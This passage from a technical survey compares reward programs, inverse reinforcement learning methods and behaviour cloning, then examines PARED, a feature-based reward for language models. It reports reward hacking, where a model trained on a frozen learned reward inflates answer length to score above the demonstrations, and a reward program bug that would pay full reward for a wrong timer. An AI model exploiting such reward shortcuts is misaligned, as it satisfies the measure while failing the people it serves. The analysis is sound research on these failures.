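The third test used recordings of people operating the clock app on Android phones. There were 12 demonstrations of setting a timer and 8 each of pausing and running a stopwatch, with a fifth of the demonstrations held back for testing. The programs, which read a text description of the screen, again separated the positive and negative examples perfectly. This is weak evidence, because the roughly 800 negative trajectories came from other apps, such as the calendar and the calculator, and a program that only recognised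 the clock app would have classified most of them correctly. The researchers also trained policies on the three tasks, but *GRACE* plots only their average success, which hides any difference between the timer and stopwatch tasks.

### Programs and networks with the same input

A later experiment comes closer to a fair comparison. In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) learned reward programs for robot arms from five demonstrations per task. Their software tracks points on the gripper and the objects through a video. GPT-4.1 writes a program that turns the points' positions into a measure of progress, and a numerical optimiser sets the program's constants. Chen and colleagues divided the work in a similar way.

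On eight simulated tasks, the programs ranked successful, partly successful and random attempts, and their ranking had a correlation of 0.80 with the correct one. When Xu and colleagues replaced the program with a neural network given the same points and training objective, the correlation was 0.60. The network followed progress within successful attempts slightly better, at 0.99 against 0.97. It had learned from five successes to recognise success, but not to give failures lower scores. With objects in new positions, the programs' lead in ranking narrowed, with a correlation of 0.57 against the network's 0.52.

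So programs seem to have an advantage even with equal input, though GPT-4.1's general knowledge still helps only the program. The variety of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Going from five demonstrations to ten hardly changed the ranking score when objects were in new positions. But on a task where the robot pulls a lever, using five demonstrations that covered only an eighth of the starting positions lowered that score from 0.92 to 0.17.

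On a real robot arm, the method also opened a box in 20 out of 20 attempts after 20 minutes of practice, compared with 8 out of 20 for the best competing neural method. After 40 minutes, the two did equally well. On a harder task, unscrewing a light bulb, the method succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts after an hour, while the neural method succeeded in none.

Xu and colleagues use these programs only for potential-based shaping, which speeds up learning, while a separate signal indicates whether the task is complete. The programs therefore show how the method measures progress, not what the demonstrator values. Even this measure can be misleading, because the method assumes that progress never goes backwards, so the program penalises a robot that pulls out a jammed peg to try again.

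*WATERFALL* (Triantafyllidis, Christianos et al., 2026) produces reward programs without demonstrations. A vision-language model writes competing programs, a policy is trained on each, and the model judges videos of the results in a tournament. *WATERFALL* treats the expert trajectories used in *GRACE* as privileged information that a robot exploring an unknown place would not have. Modelling a user, however, requires demonstrations, because they are the only part of the process that contains information about the user. A program chosen by such a tournament reflects the judging model's criteria for success.

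### How long a program can get

The driver's program has five lines, and anyone who drives could check it. The program that *GRACE* prints for setting a timer has about 220 lines, but its core is simple. It gives a reward of 0.2 for opening the timer tab, up to 0.7 more for typing the right digits in order, and 100 once the time on the screen matches the request. Most of the remaining code extracts the requested time from the instruction and the current time from the screen.

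Those parts can contain errors that are hard to notice. The function that reads the instruction looks only for digits and returns 60 seconds if it finds none. For "set a timer for half an hour", the program would give the full reward of 100 for a one-minute timer. Anyone who reads that function carefully can find and correct the mistake, but the line is easy to miss among the other 200, and no test would reveal it unless it included a request without digits. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that a reward program can be precise as code and still misaligned with the behaviour people wanted.

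Comments can mislead a reader about what a reward favours, even in a short program. The reward for Hopper has fewer than 40 lines, and one comment describes a strong bonus when features 0 and 1 are negative. But the code adds min(0, x) × 2, which is a penalty when x is negative. With the other terms included, a value of −1 lowers the reward by 2.5 and a value of +1 lowers it by 2, the reverse of what the comments suggest. The policy trained on this kind of reward still did well, probably because the largest weight is on feature 5, which is the forward velocity in the simulator's standard ordering.

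A program's length is only a rough guide to how hard it is to check. Two hundred lines that each add one named feature are tedious but manageable, because a reader can judge them one at a time. Ten independent `if` statements allow 1,024 combinations, and if their effects interact, the reader has to consider the combinations too. Memory makes a program even harder to check, because the same situation can earn different rewards depending on what came before.

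The fitness score in *GRACE* does not penalize long programs. In the experiment with all the BabyAI tasks together, however, the search began to reuse its own functions and wrote few new ones after about 10 generations. This reuse keeps a program shorter than separate code for every task would be, but a mistake in one shared function affects every task that uses it.

One remedy is to penalise long programs. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (Memery and Subr, 2026) does this for small programs that detect events such as a bounce or a collision in a physics simulation. Its fitness score subtracts penalties for long code and slow code. A language model can then write rewards in terms of the named events, so a reader sees "bounce" instead of the geometry used to detect it. Some complexity remains, because each final detector is a weighted combination of several programs,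 but a person can test each detector separately by watching when it fires.

Zhou and Li use constraints that a computer can check, such as the requirement that dropping the key cancels the reward for picking it up. The person only has to read the constraint, however long the rest of the program is. This works for errors that someone has thought of in advance, so it would have caught the one-minute timer only if the designer had already considered requests without digits.

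## Generalisation compared with end-to-end learning

Learning a reward takes more work than copying actions, and it is worth doing only if the reward still produces sensible behaviour in situations the demonstrations don't cover. The driver might set out from a friend's house, which is a new starting state. The city might reverse a one-way street, so that the same turn leads somewhere else, which is a change in dynamics. Or the driver might become a tour guide and start to care about scenery, which is a new task. A method that works under one of these changes can fail under another, and few experiments test more than one.

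### New starting states

Abbeel and Ng compared IRL with direct copying on a grid of 128 × 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions. About a tenth of the regions carried a reward, and 30% of moves were replaced by random ones. Every run began in a random cell, so a learner with few demonstrations nearly always started in a cell the expert had not visited. The IRL learner used one feature per region, so it had to learn 64 weights.

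The IRL learner's simplest competitor repeated the expert's action in any cell the expert had visited and picked an action at random elsewhere. If a demonstration passes through about 100 cells, ten demonstrations cover at most 6% of the grid, so this competitor mostly acted at random. Two other competitors recorded how often the expert took each action in each region. One chose actions at random with those frequencies, and the other always took the most common action. Both did better than the simplest competitor at first but never reached the expert's level, because a single rule for all 256 cells of a region is too coarse. The IRL learner came close to the expert after a few demonstrations, on a plot that runs from 1 to 100,000 demonstrations. It needed even fewer when Abbeel and Ng specified which regions carried a reward.

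The comparison favours IRL in several ways. The true reward fitted the 64 features exactly, and the IRL learner had the probabilities of each move's outcomes, so it could plan a path from any cell. It was also scored on the best policy it had produced, which one can identify only with the true reward. None of the competitors could infer that neighbouring cells need similar actions, as a neural network given the cell's coordinates might.

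Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment tests generalisation to new traffic, since the other cars are never in the same places twice. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately dangerous. The learner used 15 features: five for the car's position across the road and ten for the distance to the nearest car in its lane. The "nice" demonstrator avoided collisions and spent 60% of the time in the right lane, and so did the learned policy. The "nasty" demonstrator hit as many cars as possible. The policy learned from this style scored slightly higher than the demonstrator on the collision feature (0.133 against 0.117) but used the middle lane less (32% of the time against 47%). Abbeel and Ng chose each policy by inspecting the candidates, and they did not test a method that copies the driver's actions directly. Two minutes of driving were therefore enough with suitable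 features, but direct copying might also have worked.

Most of the weights look sensible. For the nice driver, the collision weight is −0.077 and the right lane has the highest weight of any lane, at 0.032. The weights for another demonstrator are easy to misread. This driver spent 71% of the time off the road on the right and swerved back only to hit cars, yet the weight for being off the road on the right is 0.056, slightly less than the 0.059 for the right lane. The preference for staying off the road presumably comes from the weights for the distance to the nearest car, which the published table omits.

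### New dynamics

A change in dynamics is harder on a copied policy, because the copied actions stop working. A learned reward can also fail if it assigns value to actions instead of outcomes. Fu and colleagues illustrate this with three places, S, A and B. Returning to S from A earns 1 and returning from B loses 1, so the expert always goes to A. A reward of 1 for the action that leads from S to A would explain this behaviour equally well. If the two actions then swap destinations, a learner with that reward keeps choosing the same action, ends up at B and loses 1 on every round trip. A reward that depends only on the state prevents this mistake, because the value stays with the place.

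Fu and colleagues tested this idea with AIRL in two simulated environments. In the first, a point must reach a target in a small maze whose opening is on the left during training and on the right in the test. In the second, an ant learns to run forwards, and in the test two of its front legs are shrunken and disabled. They used each learned reward to train a new policy in the changed environment. GAIL does not produce a reusable reward, so they reused its original policy there. The scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

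| What the learner takes to the new environment | Maze with a moved wall | Ant with two disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL reward that depends only on the state | −8.8 | 130.3 |
| AIRL reward that depends on state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAIL policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward | −8.5 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward was almost as good as the true one. On the ant, it achieved only 41% of the true reward's score, but the ant still learned a new way of moving, turning to face forwards and crawling on its hind legs. The learner in the second row serves as a control. It also retrained in the changed environment and still failed, so retraining alone does not explain the success of the state-only reward.

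AIRL's reward can be a neural network, but according to the paper's appendix, Fu and colleagues used a linear function in these tests and a network only for the part that absorbs shaping. The reward that still worked for the ant with disabled legs was therefore a weighted sum of state variables, like the driver's reward for minutes and turns. Fu and colleagues did not publish the weights, and a sum over an ant's raw joint positions and speeds might not mean much to a reader. Still, the best-known evidence that adversarially learned rewards transfer comes from a reward with a very simple form.

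Restricting the reward to states can lower performance when nothing changes between training and testing. With 50 demonstrations on the simulated HalfCheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 when its reward could depend on actions and 892 when it could not. The expert scored 1,811 and GAIL 1,643. The true reward for such bodies usually includes a penalty for effort, which a state-only reward cannot express. The drop was much smaller on the undamaged ant, from 1,239 to 1,089.

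### Rewards that fade away from the demonstrations

AIRL performs worse when the learner starts or has to finish in a new place. Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attribute this in *BC-IRL* to the maximum-entropy objective, which raises the reward of the demonstrated trajectories relative to all others. A flexible network can satisfy this objective by giving high rewards close to the demonstrated states and low rewards everywhere else, which separates the expert from other behaviour without capturing the goal.

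One example of the effect is a point that moves on a plane towards a goal in the centre, with four demonstrations that start from the four corners. AIRL's reward is high along these four paths, which form an X, and low between them. A learner that starts between the arms of the X therefore gets no information about which way to go. After 5 million practice steps from new starting points, policies trained on AIRL's reward ended at an average squared distance of 0.53 from the goal, compared with 0.04 for the new method. Even an exact version of maximum-entropy IRL, which needs no sampling, ended at 0.36.

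The X-shaped reward identifies the goal correctly, since its highest point is very near the centre. Policies trained on it for 15 million steps found the goal and ended at 0.08. Its main fault is therefore poor guidance, which makes learning slow in this small space and could make it infeasible in a large one.

BC-IRL, the new method, judges a reward by the behaviour it produces. It repeats two steps:

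1. The policy practises in the environment and takes one step of reinforcement learning on the current reward.
2. The method compares the updated policy's actions with the expert's in the demonstrated states. It then works out how a small change to the reward would have changed the policy's update, and adjusts the reward so that the next update brings the two closer.

The second step requires differentiating through the first, so the learning algorithm's updates must depend smoothly on the reward. Because the policy explores while it trains, the reward has to guide it from many states the expert never visited. On the plane, the learned reward rises smoothly towards the goal from every direction.

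Szot and colleagues then tested a simulated robot arm with seven joints, which has to bring its hand within 10 cm of a target. In the 100 demonstrations, the targets were in a cube with 20 cm sides. In the tests, the arm started from a wider range of positions and the targets were in larger cubes. The table gives success rates over three runs.

| Method | 25 cm cube | 40 cm cube | 55 cm cube |
|---|---|---|---|
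| BC-IRL reward, new policy trained on it | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| AIRL reward, new policy trained on it | 96% | 94% | 34% |
| BC-IRL policy, reused | 94% | 70% | 48% |
| AIRL policy, reused | 89% | 57% | 38% |
| GAIL policy, reused | 88% | 58% | 37% |
| Behaviour cloning, reused | 86% | 56% | 35% |

BC-IRL's lead over cloning, 76% to 35%, combines two advantages. The policies in the first two rows were trained in the new setting, while the reused ones were not. Without that training, BC-IRL led cloning by 48% to 35%. Training in the new setting, which requires a reward, added the other 28 points. In the largest cube, however, AIRL's newly trained policy was no better than its reused one. A learned reward therefore improves generalisation when it is informative in the new states, and otherwise a clone does just as well.

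The number of demonstrations hardly mattered. BC-IRL succeeded on 69% of the hardest cases with 5 demonstrations instead of 100, and on 56% with 25. These differences were no larger than the variation between runs. AIRL stayed between 38% and 48%. Additional demonstrations from the same small cube evidently add little information about what lies outside it.

BC-IRL's reward is a neural network with 128 hidden units, and Szot and colleagues warn that learned rewards could be less interpretable and lead to more opaque behaviour. A method can therefore learn from five demonstrations and generalise well without producing a reward that people can read.

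However, a person who named the right feature could do without demonstrations here. In a version of the point task with an obstacle, Szot and colleagues also tried a handwritten reward equal to how much closer each step brings the point to the goal. It trained better policies than BC-IRL's reward. A weighted sum with distance to the goal as its only feature also cannot form an X, so the overfitting they found comes from combining the maximum-entropy objective with a flexible reward, and does not apply to a short list of good features.

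### New tasks

When the task itself is new, the old reward no longer applies and the learner needs at least one new demonstration. Learning a neural reward from so few is difficult unless the learner already has some idea of what rewards tend to look like. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, obtained such a prior from other tasks. Their method, MandRIL, looks for a good starting point θ for the network's parameters. For each training task it adjusts them to a few demonstrations:

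φ = θ − α · (slope of the error on these demonstrations)

Here α is the step size, and the error comes from the maximum-entropy model and is large when the demonstrations are improbable under the reward. The method then measures the error of the adjusted reward φ on other demonstrations of the same task, and changes θ to reduce this second error, averaged over all tasks. On a new task it starts from θ and takes up to about 20 steps. Stopping early keeps the reward close to θ, roughly as a Bayesian prior centred on θ would.

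The researchers tested MandRIL in simulated houses, with 1,004 training tasks and 5 demonstrations of each new task. Some tasks required only walking to an object or room, and others required carrying an object from one place to another.

| Method | New tasks in familiar houses | Tasks in new houses |
|---|---|---|
| MandRIL | 77.3% | 82.6% |
| Maximum-entropy IRL without earlier tasks | 65.4% | 76.5% |
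| Maximum-entropy IRL with ordinary pretraining | 60.8% | 73.3% |
| MandRIL before it sees the demonstrations | 20.7% | 25.3% |
| Behaviour cloning | 4.3% | 9.4% |

Most of the lead over cloning comes from learning a reward. IRL without any earlier tasks reached 65.4%, and the learned prior added 12 points. The IRL methods could also plan with a known model of the house, which cloning did not have. Ordinary pretraining, which fits one reward to all the earlier tasks on average, did worse than no pretraining. The prior helped most with carrying objects, where it raised success in familiar houses from 42% to 52%. In a separate test with game-like pictures, it gave no advantage once the learner had 20 or more demonstrations.

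A later method, PEMIRL, combines a new task with new dynamics. Its project page, *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, describes giving the learner one demonstration of an unseen task, then changing the environment but not the goal. The learner infers a short code for the task from the demonstration and uses it to select a reward.

Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine (2022), in *Basis for Intentions*, replaced earlier demonstrations with earlier practice. Their method, BASIS, first trains by reinforcement learning on several tasks whose rewards it receives. From these it learns a set of features φ that all the tasks share and a weight vector w for each task, so that every reward has the form

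r(s, a) = φ(s, a) · w

This is the same weighted sum as in the driver's reward, except that the features are outputs of a neural network. BASIS also learns successor features, which are the feature expectations that follow from taking a given action in a given state. Multiplying them by w gives the long-run value of each action. For a new demonstrator with unknown preferences, BASIS starts w at the average of the old weight vectors and adjusts it until the demonstrated actions look likely. It also makes smaller corrections to the successor features.

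Abdulhai and colleagues state that BASIS infers rewards accurately from fewer than 100 trajectories, referring to the error in the predicted rewards. In one test, the learner had practised picking one kind of fruit at a time, and the demonstrator then picked 80% red fruit and 20% orange. BASIS had a lower error after 100 demonstrations than its competitors had after 1,000, and on a simulated highway it needed only one. Learning to behave well took far more demonstrations. Even after 10,000 in the fruit task, the learner earned a reward of 25, compared with the expert's 40, although its competitors did worse. This may be because most cells contain no fruit, so a learner can predict nearly all the rewards correctly and still misjudge the few that determine where to go.

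The most recent of these methods is MPG, which Liu and Zhang (2026) introduce in *Generalize and Guide*. It requires a few demonstrations of the new task, many recorded demonstrations of related tasks, and the chance to practise the new task. It does not require practice on the related tasks or access to their environments. Its reward is the sum of two others.

A network called the multi-task discriminator takes a demonstration and a single step, and estimates whether the step comes from an expert doing the same task. It is trained with matching steps as positive examples, and steps from other tasks or from the learner itself as negative ones. It can therefore learn to recognise in general when a step fits a demonstration, and apply this to a task with only a few demonstrations.

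The other reward deals with the problem that Szot and colleagues found, the lack of guidance away from the demonstrations. A second network estimates p(s), the number of steps it takes to get from state s back to a state the expert visited. It pushes this estimate as high as possible under two constraints: the distance is zero in the expert's states, and it can fall by at most one step's worth with each move. The learner then receives

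discriminator score + λ · [p(s) − p(s′)]

for moving from s to s′, where λ sets how much getting closer counts. Once the estimate has settled, the second term is potential-based shaping, apart from the discount factor.

MPG succeeded 81.2% of the time across nine tasks, including a maze, block stacking, and opening doors and drawers. The next best method overall, a cloned policy first trained on the related tasks, averaged 40.7%. GAIL averaged 35.9%, a version of AIRL trained on all the tasks 26.1%, and PEMIRL 11.0%. Liu and Zhang attribute PEMIRL's result to its earlier training, which used part of a fixed budget. Results varied a lot between runs on some tasks. For locking a door, MPG's 57.6% had a margin of error of 32 points, so its lead over the best cloned policy's 52.0% is weak evidence that it does better on that task.

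MPG's advantage depends on demonstrations being scarce. With 200 demonstrations of each of five tasks, it averaged 85%, while cloning, GAIL and another imitation method averaged 70%. MPG also needs a lot of practice, with training curves that run to 7 million steps on most tasks and 11 million for block stacking. That much practice is acceptable in a simulator but not with a real commuter.

### Two ways to need little data

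MandRIL, BASIS and MPG learn a new task from few demonstrations because they have already learned from other tasks. A short list of features also reduces the number of demonstrations needed, because a person has decided beforehand what could matter. Reward programs such as those in *GRACE* fall between these two approaches, since a language model decides what could matter using what it learned from text.

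When modelling a driver, the "other tasks" would be other drivers. A prior learned from a thousand commuters would let an analyst estimate a new commuter's reward from a few trips. But it would also pull the estimate for an unusual driver, such as one who enjoys turns, towards the average, especially when there are few trips. With a two-weight reward, the analyst can print the prior for the weight on turns, notice that it rules out drivers who like them, and widen it. Nobody could see this problem from the parameters of a network.

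Listing features by hand and learning a prior from earlier tasks both depend on human judgement. The list fails when it leaves out a feature that matters, and the prior fails when the new task is unlike the old ones. Abdulhai and colleagues name the second problem as the limitation of BASIS, because someone still has to design practice tasks relevant to what the demonstrator will do.

### The case for end-to-end learning

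The best argument for end-to-end learning is that a network given the raw input can find features that the author of a feature list forgot. This matters most for images, because a photo of a kitchen contains thousands of properties that might affect how someone tidies up, and no one can list them all. MandRIL learned rewards directly from the pixels of its game-like pictures and applied them when the objects had moved. In the houses, the task was somewhat easier because the input labelled every part of the view with one of 61 object classes.

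Cloning also did at least as well as IRL in some of these comparisons. Among the methods that Liu and Zhang tested against their own, the cloning methods did better on average than the IRL methods, and Liu and Zhang concluded that inferring a reliable reward from a few demonstrations can be harder than learning a policy directly. In the 55 cm cube, AIRL's reward gave no better results than cloning and took much more computation.

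Large pretrained policies strengthen the argument. These networks are trained on many robots and tasks, then adapted to a new task by ordinary cloning. Google DeepMind reported in June 2025 that its Gemini Robotics On-Device model could learn new tasks with 50 to 100 demonstrations. Such a policy needs no reward, feature list or trial and error. Like MandRIL, it needs few demonstrations because it has learned from earlier data, but on a much larger scale. The scale seems to matter. In Liu and Zhang's experiments, a clone with no pretraining averaged 37%, while two clones pretrained on the small set of related tasks averaged 40.7% and 33%.

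A pretrained policy may well be the better choice for someone who only wants a robot to fold laundry, but like any policy trained by behavioural cloning, it does not show what the demonstrator values.

Access to the whole input also carries a risk, which de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine named causal confusion in 2019. Suppose a clone learns to drive from camera recordings that show the dashboard, including a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly in the recordings, so the clone learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the clone brakes, so the clone never brakes. A clone that could not see the dashboard would be less accurate on the recordings but would drive better, because it would have to rely on the view of the road.

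De Haan and colleagues addressed this problem by training a policy that can work with any subset of the inputs, then finding the right subset by testing policies in the environment or asking the expert about a few situations. Later work studied a common special case, in which the clone receives several past frames, infers its own previous action from them and repeats it. In 2020, Wen and colleagues proposed training the clone so that its internal representation carries as little information as possible about the previous action.

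Learning a reward offers some protection against learning coincidences, because the learner usually practises or plans. If its policy never brakes, it hits the car in front, which the expert did not do, and the method can correct the reward. But an inferred reward can still depend on a coincidence, as with the driver who takes route B because of the school. Such a mistake is easier to catch in a readable reward. "Brake light on" would stand out in a list of things a driver supposedly values, and a person writing the list would probably never have included it.

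### The methods compared

None of the experiments described here compares named features with a neural reward under the same demonstrations, knowledge of the environment and practice before the environment changes. The table therefore shows what researchers have tested and does not rank the methods. It counts only demonstrations of the target task.

| Method | Demonstrations | Source of prior knowledge | Change tested | Readability |
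|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on region or lane features | A few on the grid, one two-minute drive per style | A person's features and a known or simulated environment | New starting cells, new traffic | Good, though single weights can mislead |
| Selected products of state variables | 100–150 | Measured state variables | None | Explicit formula, often without clear meaning |
| Reward programs | 8 per grid task | A language model's general knowledge | None beyond the demonstrated tasks | Good if the program is short |
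| AIRL | 50 in the tests without transfer | Restriction to a state-only reward | New dynamics, new starts and goals | Weighted sum in the dynamics tests, otherwise a network |
| BC-IRL | 5–100 for the robot arm | None, but much practice | New starts and goals | Poor |
| MandRIL | 5 in the houses | Demonstrations of 1,004 other tasks | New tasks, new houses | Poor |
| BASIS | 1 to 10,000 | Practice on related tasks with known rewards | New preferences | Few weights, but on unnamed features |
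| MPG | 5–25 where the number varied | Demonstrations of related tasks | New tasks with varied layouts | Poor |
| Behaviour cloning | Same as the method compared with it | None | New starts and goals, new tasks | No reward to read |
| Large pretrained policy | 50–100 | Data from many robots and tasks | New tasks | No reward to read |

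## Experiments on language models and individual preferences

When the behaviour is text, a demonstration is a prompt and a good answer. Developers already use such answers for supervised fine-tuning, which is behaviour cloning applied to text. The model learns to predict each next word of the demonstrator's answer, but fine-tuning doesn't produce a description of what made the answers good. A reward function inferred from the same answers could provide one, and developers could also use the function to choose between answers or train the model further.

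### A reward with eight features

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, introduced a method of this kind called PARED. It treats a whole answer as a single action and describes it with eight numbers:

- helpfulness and harmlessness, which the language model Gemma 3 27B scores from 1 to 10
- the shares of the answer that belong to each of five topics, which a statistical method finds by grouping words that tend to occur together
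- length, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words) and divided by 2,048

A logistic classifier then learns to tell demonstrations from the model's own answers using only these numbers. It converts a weighted sum of them into D, the probability that the answer is a demonstration. The reward is log D, so an answer with a D of 0.5 gets −0.69 and one with 0.9 gets −0.11. The model trains on this reward by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. As the model trains, the method keeps refitting the classifier to its latest answers. The procedure is close to GAIL, except that the classifier receives eight numbers instead of the raw text.

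GPT-5.1, rather than people, wrote the demonstrations for the main experiment. It answered each prompt twice, once with instructions for addressing adults and once with instructions for addressing children of about 9 to 13. For children, it was instructed to refuse anything risky or controversial and to suggest talking to a trusted adult. Each audience has its own classifier and therefore its own reward, but a single model learns to answer both and receives a label identifying the audience.

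Both sets of instructions also told GPT-5.1 to optimise helpfulness and safety, so two of the eight features were correct by design. An analyst of a real person's writing would have to guess them. Other features are missing. For example, the child instructions asked for simple language, but PARED has no feature for reading level, so its reward cannot directly favour simple language.

### From eight features to 44 coefficients

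The classifier uses the eight features, their eight squares and the 28 products of two different features, so it has 44 coefficients plus a constant. The squares and products let it represent a preference such as "long answers are good only if they are safe", but they make individual coefficients hard to interpret.

The first classifier for children in one of the experiments shows the problem. Leaving aside the products with topics, the effect of length on the log-odds that an answer is a demonstration is

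3.75 + 1.76 × length − 4.52 × helpfulness + 4.32 × harmlessness

with both scores divided by 10. At the demonstrations' average length of about 530 tokens, this is 7.2 for an answer that scores 2 for helpfulness and 9 for harmlessness, as a refusal might. For an answer with the two scores reversed, it is only 1.0. Longer refusals therefore look much more like demonstrations, which makes sense because the instructions asked GPT-5.1 to explain its refusals to children and to be thorough. Someone who read only the coefficient of 3.75 would miss this.

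Different sets of coefficients can produce the same scores. The five topic shares always add up to 1, so adding 1 to the coefficient on length and subtracting 1 from the coefficient on each of the five length-topic products leaves every score unchanged. PARED penalises large coefficients, which selects one of the many equivalent sets, but we learn nothing about the demonstrator from that choice. The topics also have no names and can differ between training runs.

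This reward function is still far easier to inspect than a neural network, because a developer can calculate exactly why one answer scored higher than another. However, the developer has to read the coefficients in groups, as with the products of state variables in the experiments on simulated bodies.

### How well it trained the model

The starting model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's on 400 new prompts per audience. It judged every pair in both orders, and a pair counted as a tie if the verdict changed with the order. The table shows the share of wins, excluding ties.

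| Training | Demonstrations | Adults | Children | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 500 | 46.9% | 68.6% | 57.9% |
| PARED | 500 | 68.2% | 60.8% | 64.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 500 | 57.8% | 72.8% | 65.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 4,000 | 71.9% | 85.8% | 79.0% |
| PARED | 4,000 | 75.3% | 68.7% | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 4,000 | 80.1% | 91.5% | 85.8% |
| Average of the two scores as reward | None | 75.4% | 69.3% | 72.4% |
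| Fine-tuning, then average of the two scores | 4,000 | 68.6% | 79.0% | 73.8% |

With 500 demonstrations, PARED beat fine-tuning, though only for adults. With 4,000, fine-tuning overtook it, and applying PARED after fine-tuning worked best. This agrees with the theory that a short list of features helps most when data is scarce. But 500 is far more than the handful of trips that might be enough for the driver.

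The last two rows test whether PARED learned anything from the demonstrations by using a reward that simply averages the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, with no classifier. Without fine-tuning, this average did as well as PARED with 4,000 demonstrations and better than PARED with 500, although it used the prompts from the larger set. Most of PARED's performance without fine-tuning may therefore come from Gemma's scores. After fine-tuning, PARED was clearly better, with a win rate of 85.8% against 73.8% for the average. But with Gemma 3 4B as the starting model, the average did better after fine-tuning, winning 75.9% against PARED's 61.8%.

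It is also unclear why PARED helped after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned Qwen model's answers were already close to the demonstrations in the eight features, and PARED moved them further away, increasing a measure of the distance from 0.0075 to 0.0236. The judge's ratings still improved, so closer imitation in these features can't explain the gain. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain may reflect the judge's bias toward a certain style or length.

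The researchers also used the reward to choose among finished answers, which requires no training. For each prompt, they took 16 answers from the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B and compared the highest-reward answer with a random one of the others. The highest-reward answer won 54.1% of the time for adults, which could be chance, and 62.7% for children.

This gain is modest given how accurate the classifiers seemed. With a demonstration and a GPT-OSS answer picked at random, the classifier for adults scored the demonstration higher 83% of the time, and the one for children 91% of the time. The researchers suggest that the 16 answers were too similar for the choice to matter much. Another of their tests suggests that much of the classifiers' accuracy also came from recognising which model had written an answer, which doesn't help in choosing between answers by the same model. When GPT-5.1 wrote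 both sets of answers, with and without the special instructions, the rate for the two audiences together fell from about 87% to 68%.

### The length shortcut

Wiliński and colleagues also trained the fine-tuned Qwen model on a frozen reward, using classifiers that they fitted once and never updated. Both classifiers had positive coefficients on length and on its square. For adults, these two terms alone multiply the odds that an answer is a demonstration by about 10 when its length grows from 574 to 1,480 tokens.

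The model's answers grew by exactly that much during training, although the demonstrations averaged only 532 tokens. By the end, the classifiers scored a demonstration above one of the model's answers only 8% of the time. The reward thus rated the model's answers as more like the demonstrator's than the demonstrations themselves, even though the answers had become far too long. The model won 58.1% of comparisons with the starting model, down from 79.0% before this training.

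Refitting the classifiers during training suppressed the shortcut. Once the model writes longer answers than the demonstrator, length distinguishes the model's answers from the demonstrator's, so the next fit stops rewarding it. Average length rose only from 553 to 648 tokens, and the model won 85.8% of comparisons. The answers were still about a fifth longer than the demonstrations. The same frozen reward did not greatly increase length when training started from the original model, so the failure depends on the starting point too.

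A developer who had read the coefficients could instead have removed length from the features. With the other seven, the frozen reward reached 83.7% after fine-tuning, and refitting raised this only to 84.6%. The researchers judged the seven-feature models in a separate batch, so small differences from the 85.8% mean little, but removing length seems to have prevented most of the damage.

Refitting also changes what the coefficients mean. The first classifier describes how the demonstrator differs from the starting model. A positive coefficient on length means that GPT-5.1 wrote longer answers than Qwen, not that longer answers are always better. Later classifiers describe only the differences that remain after some training, so their coefficients, like the intermediate weights in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, can't be read as the demonstrator's values.

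### Readable weights on unreadable features

The main objection to calling PARED readable is that another language model supplies its two most meaningful features. Gemma reads the conversation and a page of scoring instructions, then returns a single integer without an explanation. A developer can see that helpfulness counts in favour of an answer but not why a particular answer got a 7, whereas anyone can check the driver's minutes with a watch.

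The names can also mislead. The scoring instructions define helpfulness as doing what the user asked, even if the request is dangerous, so a sensible refusal to explain how to build a weapon gets a 1 or 2. A negative coefficient on helpfulness in the child reward might alarm a reader, but it could just mean that the demonstrator refuses more often.

The length shortcut was easy to find because length is a plain count. If the model had instead learned to write confident nonsense that Gemma rates as helpful, the coefficient on helpfulness would look reasonable, and reading the reward would not reveal the problem. Someone would have to read the answers and compare them with Gemma's scores. People can do this by scoring a sample of answers themselves under the same instructions, which lets them estimate the error in Gemma's scores without understanding how Gemma produces them. But the estimate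 may not hold for the unusual answers that training produces.

### Placing a new user with a few comparisons

PARED learns one reward for all adults and one for all children. A reward for one person has to rely on much less data, and most people will not write hundreds of model answers. The two methods below ask the user to choose between pairs of answers instead. They learn from comparisons, not demonstrations, so they are not IRL in the strict sense, but the reward has the same form as the driver's:

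reward for user h = w_h · φ(prompt, answer)

All users share the features φ, but each has their own weights w_h. The difference in reward between two answers determines how likely the user is to prefer each, by the same formula as for the driver's choice between two routes.

In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to compute the features, using many people's comparisons, each labelled with who made it. For a new user, they freeze the network and fit only the weights by logistic regression, which is a convex problem, like fitting the driver's weights.

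"Learning Readable Reward Functions from Few Demonstrations to Model User Behaviour" tested its method on simulated users who liked or disliked each of 13 properties of an answer, such as its length or its number of adverbs. The network did not receive these properties and had to learn 32 features from 60 simulated raters. The table shows how often it then predicted a new user's choices correctly.

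| Comparisons from the new user | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 54.8% | 57.5% | 58.9% | 70.5% | 76.6% | 79.0% |

An ordinary reward model that ignores who is choosing was right about 63% of the time, so treating the new user as an average person is better with five comparisons or fewer. Fitting personal weights to the ordinary model's features after ten comparisons did not help either. The features have to come from training that distinguishes between raters, because other training does little to make the network represent what people disagree about.

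Barreto and colleagues also proved a bound on the prediction error that depends on the number of raters. With a fixed number of raters, part of the bound remains no matter how many comparisons each rater makes. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when every comparison comes from a newly sampled rater.

The simulated users give the method an advantage because their preferences are weighted sums, as the method assumes. In a second test, existing reward models trained on human preferences replaced the simulated users. After 50 comparisons, the method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases, but its lead was often small.

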